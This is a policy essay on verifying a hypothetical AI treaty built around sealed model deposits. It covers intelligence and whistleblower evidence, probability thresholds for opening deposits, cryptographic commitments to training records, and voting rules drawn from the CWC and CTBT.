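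The other claim concerned high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq had in fact tried to buy large quantities of them, and some thought they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. Because it knew exactly what it was accused of buying, it could answer in detail, with designs, purchase records and minutes of meetings. The IAEA traced the unusually exact specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from imported rockets before 1987, and concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Intelligence on AI could easily go wrong in the same way. State B might correctly report that State A had bought 50,000 advanced chips but be mistaken about their purpose.

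The searches did not persuade the accusers. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told Blix before the war that British intelligence was "clear" that Saddam Hussein had restarted his weapons programmes. Blix says he told Blair in the same conversation that intelligence had led to results at only three sites. Blix was inclined to believe in the weapons too, but he wanted evidence, and he had warned against treating weapons that were "not accounted for" as weapons that existed. Similarly, if 2,000 chips are missing from State A's register, they may be in a secret data centre or they may have been scrapped.

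Two famous cases cannot show how often intelligence is right, but they suggest that it is more useful after inspectors have found a discrepancy themselves than as a substitute for one. The type of intelligence probably mattered too. In North Korea the key pictures showed physical changes at known sites, whereas many of the tips about Iraq came from defectors, some of whom wanted to overthrow its government.

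Intelligence about AI may depend even more on people and intercepted messages. A satellite can show that State A has built a large data centre, and perhaps how much heat it gives off, but not what the chips are computing. In DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*, Blix likewise said that satellites show the roofs of weapons factories but not what goes on beneath them. He took this as a reason for inspectors to work more closely with intelligence services, even after Iraq.

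### When the accuser will not say how it knows

Suppose State B learns from a spy that a training run passed the legal limit on the night of 4 May, and only six people in State A know the exact time. If State B includes the time in its request, State A will question those six people. If State B leaves it out, the accusation will be too general for State A to answer with more than a general denial. Even if the accusation rests on a reading from a faulty meter, State A may be unable to show this because it does not know about the reading.

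The IAEA faced this problem when member states gave it documents about alleged nuclear weapons studies in Iran. Iran denied carrying out the studies and asked for the original documents or at least copies. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. It also asked Iran to identify which parts were accurate and which it considered fabricated, though it is hard to see how Iran could do that properly without the documents.

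Secrecy also makes it harder for the accuser to notice its own mistakes. Blix observed that a doctoral student must defend a thesis against an opponent and a prosecutor cross-examines in court, but it is hard to find people to challenge secret intelligence in the same way. A treaty can address the problem in several ways, each with a serious drawback.

State B could show its evidence to the secretariat alone. The staff would study the original material, question State B about where it came from and give the council an assessment. This kind of scrutiny can help a great deal. IAEA specialists exposed the Niger documents as forgeries within about five weeks of receiving the American copies. The secretariat could also protect State B's source when it questioned State A, for instance by asking for records of twenty training runs when it was interested in only one.

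But State A would then have to trust staff who had seen evidence that it could not see, and it would suspect some of them of working for State B. Blix's rule for Iraq was "one-way traffic", meaning that intelligence services could tell inspectors where to look but should get nothing in return. Iraq feared that inspectors would pass what they learned about its conventional weapons to foreign intelligence agencies, and State A would have similar fears about its AI methods. The council would also vote on evidence it had not examined, unless it met in closed session as the IAEA's board did over North Korea.

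A second safeguard is to require another, independent source. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deposits are false, and a source raises the alarm over 80 per cent of the false ones and, by mistake, over 10 per cent of the honest ones. It will be right about 40 deposits and wrong about 95, so fewer than one alarm in three will be justified. If two such sources work independently and both have to raise the alarm, they will be right about 32 deposits and wrong about roughly ten. More than three-quarters of the remaining alarms will then be justified, at the cost of missing eight more false deposits. (All these rates are invented.)

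A second source adds no corroboration if it merely repeats the first. The Niger documents came to the IAEA from several states, but according to the CIA paper the United States had received them from a foreign government. The secretariat therefore cannot work out how many independent sources there are by counting the governments that make an accusation. It has to trace each report to its origin, which is another reason for State B to reveal its source to the secretariat. Corroboration from a different kind of evidence, such as the North Korean samples, is better still. For a deposit, this might be electricity records or the traffic recorded at the boundary of a data centre. A strict two-source rule would still protect a careful cheat whose breach left only one trace.

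The third possibility is to bar unlawfully obtained evidence. Without some such limit, the treaty would reward State B for breaking into State A's laboratories in search of a violation, and the intruders might also take the weights. But a general bar would exclude much true information, because most spying breaks the law of the country where it happens, and lawyers disagree about when it breaks international law. The bar would also be hard to apply unless State B explained how it got the evidence, which it wants to avoid.

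A narrower bar seems more workable. It would exclude only evidence obtained by breaking into the depository or tampering with the treaty's monitoring equipment, since either would damage the system the treaty relies on. Other evidence could at least have to be disclosed to the secretariat before a request is considered, and independently corroborated before anyone decrypts the weights. State B could keep its source secret from State A, but it could not demand a deep opening without that corroboration.

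### How the CTBT settled the use of national intelligence

The states negotiating the CTBT argued over whether intelligence belonged in the treaty. They were building an international network of sensors to detect explosions, and some delegations wanted inspection requests to rest on that network alone. These delegations objected to national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations. Some states had far more of these than others, and the objectors feared they would use them selectively against their rivals. The United States insisted on using national technical means both to judge compliance and to support inspection requests.

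The United States largely won. A request may rest on data from the international network, on "any relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. In return, the sceptics got a condition that states must collect the information in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". According to the US commentary, these last words add no new limit because respect for sovereignty was already such a principle. Both sides could therefore accept the text without agreeing on what it ruled out.

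The compromise offers less protection than it appears to, because the treaty leaves the meaning of the condition open. The word "technical" adds another limit, since it seems to rule out a request based only on a defector's account, however detailed. The requirement to submit all the data behind a request also suits seismic signals better than human sources, who could be arrested if the data identified them.

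The CTBT's sensor network better addresses the complaint about inequality because every party has equal access to its data, so a small state can check for itself whether the ground shook. Under an AI treaty without shared monitoring, accusations would come mainly from the few governments with large intelligence services, and most of the council could only decide whether to believe them. If data centre records were shared, the other members could compare them with State B's claims.

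### What counts as "credible information"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with a looser test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. It lists state intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections among the means of finding hidden chips. The draft provides for inspecting sites rather than opening sealed models.

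*Article X*, the web version of If Anyone Builds It's clause on inspections, allows the treaty's agency to inspect a suspected site "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", but does not define "credible". Parties can request an inspection, and the agency's own analysts can bring a matter to the executive council. The council may seek more information, propose an inspection or drop the case. A majority must approve any inspection.

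One argument for leaving the word open is that the drafters cannot foresee every way of hiding a training run, and a cheat could learn from a detailed definition which traces to avoid leaving. But in a dispute, enough council members could make an undefined test mean whatever they want. The Niger documents could have passed a casual version of it, as they concerned a specific deal and came from several governments. They failed only when specialists compared them with authentic letters.

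A better test would examine where the information came from. The secretariat should know who first reported the fact, whether that person could have observed it, and whether the report matches anything the secretariat can check itself. The source's motives matter too, though a person with a grudge may still be telling the truth. On this test, the pictures of North Korea would count as credible, because the buried site resembled a known waste store and the samples suggested that waste was missing. A report from an unnamed defector would not count as credible if the government that passed it on refused to let the secretariat question him. Information that passes this test should allow the council to consider a request, but a deeper opening would need stronger proof.

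The phrase "dangerous AI activities" is also a problem because it may cover conduct that breaks no rule. A request to open a deposit should have to allege a breach of a particular provision. Otherwise, State B could demand an opening simply because State A's newest model alarmed it.

Article X also forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification by national technical means. This might cover conduct like the burial of the North Korean site. But a state also conceals information when it encrypts its weights and shields its data centres against spies, and a sealed deposit depends on such measures. The CTBT explicitly gives parties the right to protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty. A deposit treaty would need a similar exception for ordinary security measures.

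### Reports from whistleblowers

Article X also makes "credible information" part of the test for protecting whistleblowers. Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers qualify if, in good faith, they provide such information about actual, attempted or planned violations, or about other activities that carry a serious risk of human extinction. Parties must prevent dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and other reprisals against them and against relatives and associates who help them or are at risk. Non-disclosure agreements cannot prevent a protected report. The agency must offer confidential channels and let people report anonymously, and parties must offer asylum and safe transit.

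It is a mistake to use one phrase to define both which reports earn protection for the person making them and which reports justify an inspection. If "credible" sets a high standard, an engineer who honestly misreads a log may lose her protection, and others will keep quiet. If it sets a low standard to protect her, the same report may be enough to justify an inspection. Her protection should depend on whether she honestly and reasonably believed what she reported, while the decision to inspect should depend on how well the evidence holds up when checked.

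The clause also covers people who take their information to "the ISIA or a Party" (the ISIA is the treaty's agency). An engineer could therefore take State A's secrets to State B and claim protection as a whistleblower. State B would have to offer her asylum and would gain an expert who knew how State A trains its models. State A is unlikely to accept that. A deposit treaty could limit protection to disclosures that are made to the secretariat and are needed to reveal a breach. Asylum in a country outside the dispute would reduce the suspicion that State B had recruited her.

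Anonymous reports are safer for the writer but harder to assess, because the secretariat cannot tell whether the writer was in a position to know. The defectors' stories about Iraq show the risk of relying on testimony alone. Even the best-placed defector, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, did not lead inspectors to any hidden weapons. After he fled in 1995, Iraq handed over documents from his farm which showed that it had lied about its biological weapons. The documents were valuable because inspectors could examine them.

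A whistleblower can sometimes give the secretariat evidence about an AI model that it can check without seeing any secrets. Suppose an engineer believes that State A deposited a weak model and is running a stronger one. She could send the secretariat the hash of the file in use and the name of the data centre. The hash alone would prove nothing, because anyone can invent a string of digits. But staff could ask State A to let them hash the model running at that site. If the result matched hers and differed from the hash of the deposited file, the secretariat would know that the site was running a different file from the one deposited, as she had reported. It would still have to rule out a harmless software update before treating the difference as fraud.

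## How strong the evidence must be for each degree of opening

Even if the whistleblower's hash matches the file running in State A's data centre, the council cannot be certain of fraud, so it has to act on a probability. The required probability depends on what the council wants to do. Recomputing a hash does almost no harm to an innocent state, but nobody can take back a copy of the weights once State B has it.

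### Deriving a threshold

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence so far, that State A has broken the treaty. If it has, opening the deposit brings a benefit V, because the other parties learn of the violation and can respond. If it has not, opening costs C, mostly in exposed secrets and lost trust. On average, opening gains pV and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pV > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(V + C).

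Here are some invented values, in arbitrary units:

| Degree of opening | Cost if there is no breach (C) | Benefit if there is one (V) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the commitment | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Reading of records | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Neutral test | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Supervised access | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Handing over a copy | 300 | 100 | 75% |

The benefit grows about fivefold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the harm grows 300-fold. Other people would choose other numbers, but plausible ones are unlikely to reverse the order.

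These thresholds compare each opening with leaving the deposit shut, so they are too low when a milder opening could answer the same question. Suppose State B wants a copy, but supervised access is available. On the figures above, the copy adds only 20 to the benefit and 250 to the cost, so the council should prefer it only if p exceeds 250/270, or about 93 per cent. Similarly, a 20 per cent chance of a breach does not justify a neutral test if the training records would settle the matter. It may justify one if the dispute is about what the model can do, since the records contain little evidence of that.

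The formula has a long history outside arms control. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss Kaplan's 1968 argument that courts should decide cases by weighing expected benefits and harms, along with the rival view that a judge's task is to find the truth. That view has less force here, because opening the material is itself a way to find the truth. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer security alerts, and adds that staff should escalate a very uncertain alert that falls slightly below the threshold. This extra rule would be sensible for commitment checks but reckless for handing over copies.

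### How a small opening informs the next decision

Suppose State B alleges that the model in deposit 37 exceeds a cap on offensive cyber capability. The council puts the probability of a breach at 20 per cent, just enough for a neutral test. The test detects 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant deposits.

In 100 such cases, 20 deposits would break the cap. The test would flag 18 of them, along with 8 of the 80 that comply. Of the 26 positive results, 18 would be right, so a positive result raises the probability of a breach from 20 to about 69 per cent. A negative result lowers it from 20 to about 3 per cent, because only 2 of the 74 negative results would be wrong.

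Odds make the calculation quicker. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if there is a breach divided by its chance if there is none. For a positive result the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 4.

At 69 per cent the council could send in inspectors under supervision to find out why the model failed. It still could not hand over a copy, even at the 75 per cent threshold. After a negative result it should close the case, because 3 per cent would not justify even a commitment check. If State A is innocent, it therefore stands to gain from the test, since nine times out of ten it will then avoid anything more intrusive.

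A second positive result would raise the odds to 81 to 4, a probability of about 95 per cent, but only if the two tests were independent. Running the same test again may repeat the same mistake, so records of what the model did in use would be more helpful than a repeat.

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a medical test is useful only if its result could change the treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that two American doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out when this is so by adding two thresholds. A doctor should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower one, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. For supervised access, which has a threshold of 38 per cent, the neutral test could change the decision only if p starts between about 6 and 85 per cent.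 Below that range the inspectors would be refused access even after a positive result, and above it they would be given access even after a negative one. Any harm or expense from the test itself narrows the range at both ends.

### When states cannot agree on the numbers

State A will insist that C is enormous, and State B will insist that V is. They will also disagree about p, since State A knows what it has done and has every reason to call the accusation baseless. Setting a threshold is hard even in medicine, where doctors and patients mostly want the same thing. Pauker and Kassirer described the treatment threshold in 1975, but according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, doctors still have no agreed way to set it.

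One answer is to use the formula in reverse. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) start from the probability, p, and calculate how much worse missing a real case would have to be than acting wrongly to justify acting. This critical ratio is (1 − p)/p. At 20 per cent it is 4, so acting makes sense only if missing a real case is at least four times as bad as acting wrongly. A council member can probably say whether missing a breach is four times as bad as testing an innocent state's model, even if she could not assign a number to either harm.

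In one example, Nixon and colleagues consider a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine and about a 6 per cent chance of developing symptoms, which gives a ratio of about 16. They ask separately whether the ratio holds for her health, for public health and for money, and decide against antibiotics because none of the three supports them. A council could do the same with military secrets, commercial secrets and confidence in the treaty, and would not have to add the three together if they all supported the same decision.

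Members may also be able to use a range for p instead of agreeing on a single figure. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) does this for an arms control inspection between two fictitious states, using a design from verification researchers at AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. Its model lets analysts set limits on some probabilities they don't know. Suppose council members put the initial probability for deposit 37 anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. A positive neutral test raises that range to 50 to 79 per cent. The whole range is above the 38 per cent needed for supervised access, so members can agree to that without agreeing on the initial probability. If the threshold for a copy were 75 per cent, they would still disagree about allowing one.

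The test's error rates also need protection from tampering. In the same model, the host state supplies a pool of measuring devices, and the inspecting state chooses which to use and which to take away and check for tampering. If State A could tamper with the computers that test its deposit, the 90 per cent detection rate could not be relied on.

People also tend to misjudge p, the starting probability. Nixon and colleagues cite a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. Diplomats are unlikely to do better. The secretariat should therefore publish each test's error rates and a table that converts any starting probability into the probability after the result. The members would choose the starting probability.

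Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, observes that weighing the two kinds of error against each other, as the formula does, accounts only for what happens after the decision. But states will also adjust to the threshold beforehand. If the council never orders a test below 20 per cent, State A can cheat as long as the traces it leaves add up to less than that. Random audits reduce this risk because they require no suspicion. A very low threshold also does harm, because developers may avoid lawful research that looks suspicious.

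### Standards of proof in words

Negotiators would probably prefer words to percentages, as courts do. US law has several verbal standards for how strong the evidence must be. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American trial judges, nearly all from state courts, translated six of these standards into percentages.

| Standard | Typical use | Average | Standard deviation |
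|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping someone briefly | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | 55% | 17.6 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 7.0 points |

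The standard deviation measures how widely the judges differed. For reasonable suspicion, it is so large that two judges could agree there was a 30 per cent chance of wrongdoing and still rule in opposite ways. McCauliff, a law professor, had earlier surveyed federal judges, and their average for the same standard was only 31 per cent. If judges from one country, who use these terms at work, differ this much, a council of nine states with different legal traditions will probably differ more.

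These standards are also too high for the milder openings. Even the weakest averages 42 per cent, about twice what the invented values require for a neutral test and eight times what they require for a commitment check. A treaty that demanded "reasonable suspicion" before anyone could recompute a hash would make the mildest opening much too difficult. "Clear and convincing evidence", however, happens to be close to the 75 per cent threshold for handing over a copy.

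International courts are no more consistent in how they word the standard of proof. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has asked for "sufficiency of evidence", proof "in a convincing manner" and "fully conclusive evidence". *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that these may be different wordings of three familiar standards.

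Numbers can also mislead. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 2004 case in Washington, DC, in which the only evidence against a juvenile accused of robbery came from a victim who rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The appeal court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because an earlier survey showed that judges expected more than 70 or 80 per cent certainty. A dissenting judge called quantifying reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He had a point, because a witness who feels 80 per cent sure is not necessarily right 80 per cent of the time. The council should be just as wary if State B says its spies are "90 per cent confident".

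The best wording may combine words and numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, but members of the public in one study took the phrase to mean about 65 to 75 per cent. The study also found that people understood risks most accurately when they saw words and numbers together. A treaty could allow a neutral test when there is "a substantial possibility, of about one in five or more", which would at least stop a member from reading the phrase as "more likely than not".

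### A cryptographic escrow for North Korea

C depends on how much an opening reveals. If the secretariat could read one record and leave the rest sealed, the council could act on weaker evidence. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way to do this for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete list of the sites before disarmament began, and North Korea feared that the list would be used to pick targets if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

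The method uses a hash tree. With four sites, North Korea hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, and publishes only the root.

To prove later that site 4 was on the list, North Korea reveals the entry for site 4 along with h3 and h12. Inspectors hash the entry to get h4, combine it with h3 to get h34, combine that with h12, and compare the result with the published root. If they match, the entry was there from the start. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites, because each entry contains a secret random number.

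The owner of an ordinary list can prove that a site is on it, but must reveal the whole list to prove that a site is absent. Philippe and colleagues avoid this by giving every point on a grid of the country its own position in a hash tree. The grid covers seven degrees of longitude and six of latitude with a point at every minute, which makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, give the route from the root to its entry, with each digit meaning left or right. A proof needs 18 hashes of 32 bytes, or 576 bytes. Only 100 to 200 points would be likely to contain a site. The other entries would record that nothing is there, but would look the same from outside.

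If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would open only the entry for those coordinates. If the entry listed a site, both sides would wait for a scheduled inspection. If it listed none, a special inspection would follow, and North Korea could no longer claim it had always meant to declare the site. North Korea would therefore have a reason to make the list complete from the start.

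The entries open in layers. The outer message gives the type of site, its location and its status, and ends with the hash of an inner message. The inner message holds details such as the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium. North Korea could reveal the outer message months before the inner one, but could not change the details in between. The outer message also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

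The two sides would still have to negotiate the order of inspections. Random selection would give the Americans more confidence, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites the Americans already know about. The scheme also depends on the hash function being secure. Researchers have found two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, so Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions in a way that stays secure as long as one of them does. Each side could then contribute a function it trusts.

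### What carries over to AI records

State A could build a similar tree for its computing. With 200 data centres, it would need 10,400 entries a year, one for each centre each week. The outer message would record whether training took place and how much computation it used. The inner message would describe the data and the method and give the hash of the model at the end of the week. If State B alleged illegal training at one centre from January to March, State A would open about 13 entries. An entry of "no training" would commit State A to a claim that electricity records might disprove.

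States could start before they have a treaty. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) argued that countries should commit to their warhead records early, so that they could later prove the history of particular weapons. AI companies could likewise commit to hashes of this year's training logs at little cost, and the hashes would disclose nothing in the meantime.

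If North Korea declares twelve missiles at a site, inspectors can count them. Checking whether an AI record is true is much harder, because they would have to repeat part of a calculation that has already ended. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer first hand over only hashes of its training transcript, which records the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The checks come later, on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Until then, the developer must store the intermediate versions, each of which may take up terabytes.

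*OVIG* (2026) would have the owner commit to the starting model and training data in advance and publish the rules and schedule, so that nobody can invent a training history afterwards. *Training Witnesses* (2026) goes further and calls for commitments at every training step. A simple version would make the record far too long to produce and check, so the paper tries to develop shorter fingerprints.

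Scher and Thiergart note that the operator gives the trusted data centre the whole training transcript, even if the centre repeats only a few stretches of the training. No person has to read the transcript, but a thief could find all of it in one place. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, would avoid this disclosure, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for training runs of this size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists checking training transcripts as needing research and development.

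Weights are the material least suited to being opened in pieces. Inspectors can learn what is at one site from a single entry in the North Korean tree, but they would learn almost nothing about whether a model can design a weapon from a million numbers in the middle of it, because its abilities depend on the weights working together. To find out what the model can do, staff have to load all of the weights and run a neutral test.

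Pieces of the weights can still show which model produced an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to the weights and to every intermediate value in a calculation. The checker picks a random path from the output back to the input and verifies the arithmetic at each point along it. If a path through a trillion-weight model had 100 steps with 10,000 weights at each, the checker would see a million weights. Like the Glass Perimeter, this could help link the deposit to a model in use, assuming the commitment to the weights is correct.

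### When refusal counts as evidence

State A may refuse to open an entry, to let staff hash a running model or, if it holds part of the key, to unlock the deposit. The treaty may treat such a refusal as a breach in itself, but whether it is also evidence of the breach that State B alleged depends on how often honest states would refuse the same request.

Suppose 80 per cent of cheating states would refuse a neutral test, but only 10 per cent of honest states would. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so a refusal raises the probability of a breach from 20 to 67 per cent. If State B demands a copy of the weights instead, perhaps 95 per cent of cheating states and 90 per cent of honest states would refuse, and a refusal raises the probability only from 20 to 21 per cent. The council should therefore draw strong conclusions only when a state refuses a mild opening. Otherwise State B could demand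 something no state would accept and present the refusal as proof of a breach.

The ICJ (1949) faced a similar question about how strong evidence must be. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, with loss of life. Britain claimed that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and relied heavily on one witness. The court rejected this claim because such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

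The court then asked whether Albania had at least known about the mines. It held that Albania's control of the waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control made direct proof hard for Britain to obtain, Britain could rely more freely on inference, if it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire on passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest one was only 500 metres from the shore. Albania later protested against the British minesweeping but not against the mines, and opened no investigation. The court concluded that Albania must have known.

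State A controls its data centres much as Albania controlled its coast, so the council should be able to ask it for an explanation and take an evasive answer into account. In the Corfu case, Albania's silence was only one of several facts that supported the same conclusion. The court also needed near-certainty because it was deciding whether Albania was responsible and might owe compensation. A council that only wants to run a neutral test can count similar silence as evidence while requiring much less certainty.

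In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Serbia submitted records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages removed, and the court did not order it to produce the full text. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, told IWPR that the court said it already had enough evidence (*Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*). The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, argued in his dissent from the judgment (ICJ, 2007) that the judges should have required the unedited documents or, failing that, been more willing to draw inferences.

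A deposit treaty could give State A fewer excuses than Serbia had, because neutral staff could read the missing passages without publishing them. If State A still refused, the hash tree would let the council see which entries remained closed and prevent State A from rewriting them later. Any inference from the refusal would concern only those weeks at that data centre.

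## Who decides, and what happens if they do not agree

Suppose State B asks for a neutral test of the model in deposit 37. Four of the nine council members vote for the test, three vote against it, and two abstain. If the treaty requires five members to approve a test, the deposit stays closed. If the treaty instead allows a test unless five members object, the test goes ahead. With the same votes, the outcome depends on whether the treaty's default is to refuse the test or allow it.

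Before choosing a default, the drafters have to choose who decides. A council of states is only one candidate.

### Possible deciders

The secretariat could decide fastest, since its staff understand the technology and will usually have seen the evidence. But governments have been reluctant to let technical staff judge them. In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the CTBT negotiations, Johnson (2009) recounts that most delegations thought only states should assess compliance, because it takes political judgement. The United States wanted the treaty's data centre only to process the sensor readings and pass them on. Other delegations objected that very few countries could analyse the readings in time, so most would have no real part in the decision. The negotiators settled on having the centre filter the data by agreed criteria and give states some technical help. A deposit treaty could divide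 the work similarly, with the secretariat reporting what the evidence shows and someone else deciding what to do about it.

A council of states has more authority, since its members' governments would have to enforce whatever follows from its decision. But those governments have allies and trading partners, and may vote with them in mind.

A panel of experts or judges might be more impartial, but State A and State B would fight over the appointments. Courts are also slow. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 on mine explosions that had happened in the Corfu Channel in 1946. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses experts as advisers rather than judges. If one state finds another's explanation inadequate, the convention's council can have a group of experts examine the information and report the facts.

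If State B alone could order an opening, no friend of State A could prevent it. Fear of retaliation might restrain two rivals with comparable models, as with the Glass Perimeter's audits. But a state with no advanced models of its own could demand openings every month at very little risk.

The treaty might instead set an automatic rule, such as requiring the secretariat to read the training records whenever a data centre draws twice its declared electricity for 30 days. Nobody can lobby such a rule, and small countries do not have to offend a powerful one. But somebody still has to certify the meter readings, and the records would be opened even if a new cooling system explained the extra electricity.

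These options can be combined. Under the CWC, one state starts an inspection, the head of the secretariat checks the paperwork, and a council can call the inspection off.

### Approval and blocking

The CTBT's negotiators disagreed for a long time about whether an inspection should need the council's approval (a "green light") or start unless the council blocked it (a "red light"). Johnson writes that the names confused some observers, because the red-light procedure was the easier one for an accuser.

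When a council of n members needs k votes to make a decision, any n − k + 1 members can prevent it by withholding their votes. If seven of nine votes are required, three members are enough. Under an approval rule, where the deposit opens only if seven members vote to open it, those three can keep it closed. Under a blocking rule, where it opens unless seven members vote to stop it, they can get it opened. Raising the required majority therefore protects State A under an approval rule but exposes it under a blocking rule.

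Withholding a vote is also easier than casting one. A member can abstain, stay away or say that its instructions have not arrived. If the treaty calculates the required majority from all members, not just those voting, each of these makes the default outcome more likely. This matters a good deal when the inspected state is powerful, because many governments would rather not go on record for or against it.

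### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC has a strong blocking rule. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory. It sends the request to the council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete, helps correct it if necessary, and starts preparations. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

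The council also has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a three-quarter majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The council has 41 members, so the inspection goes ahead unless 31 vote against it. If 11 members don't vote, it can't be stopped, and some might miss the vote only because it is night in their capitals.

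Governments did not reach this rule easily. Johnson writes that the United States proposed in 1984 that a panel of selected states could call for inspections "anytime, anywhere". In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, indicated that he could accept such inspections in principle. American officials then disagreed about whether they wanted them, and in 1991 the United States proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. Some observers think it had made the original offer only to embarrass the Soviet Union. Most states came to favour strong inspection powers after the Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors. An Australian and British compromise added protection for sensitive sites and measures against hostile requests. This history suggests that governments favour intrusive inspections most when they expect other states to be inspected, and State A and State B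 would probably feel the same about opening deposits.

The case for a blocking rule has three premises:

1. Evidence of a breach may disappear within days.
2. Some council members will not vote to inspect an ally or a powerful state, however good the evidence is.
3. A mistaken inspection does limited harm, because the inspected state can shield secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

If all three premises are true, inspecting a few innocent states is better than giving a guilty one time to remove evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the third premise by letting the inspected state protect confidential information and propose alternatives to full access.

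The second premise can also count against the rule. Members that would never vote to inspect a friend may also refuse to vote against a friend's request. State B's inspection can then go ahead on a weak case if only 11 of the 41 members are loyal or silent. A member that finds the suspicion honest but poorly supported has no proper ground for stopping the inspection, because under the convention the council does not judge whether a breach is likely.

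As Baker and colleagues note, no challenge inspection has taken place under the convention, so it is unknown how the rule would work in a real dispute.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

Many of the diplomats who negotiated the CTBT had also worked on the CWC, and some wanted to reopen the same dispute. The United States now pressed for simple decisions and quick access. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be a rare last resort. According to Johnson, China worried about espionage, and Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its sensitive facilities.

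The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty uses the approval rule, so an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it. The council has 96 hours to decide. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can prevent an inspection without giving a reason. According to the US commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the threshold of 30 was a compromise, since some states had wanted two thirds. It is halfway between a simple majority (26 votes) and two thirds (34).

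The seats are divided among six regions, and the three largest regions have 29 seats between them. An inspection therefore needs support from at least four regions, which makes it hard for a single bloc to get one approved.

The council votes again as the inspection proceeds, and the default changes with the question:

| Question | If too few members vote | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
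| Start the inspection | It does not start | 30 to approve |
| Continue after the progress report | It continues | 26 to stop |
| Drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 to approve |
| Extend beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | It ends | 26 to approve |
| End early on the inspectors' advice | It ends | 34 to continue |

The progress report is due within 25 days of approval, and until then the inspectors may use only some of their methods. If 30 members voted to start the inspection and all the others opposed it, five of the 30 would have to change their votes to stop it at that stage.

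Drilling is more intrusive than walking around a site, yet it needs four fewer votes than the inspection itself. One justification might be that the request for an inspection comes from a government that may want to embarrass a rival, whereas the inspectors propose drilling after they have seen the site.

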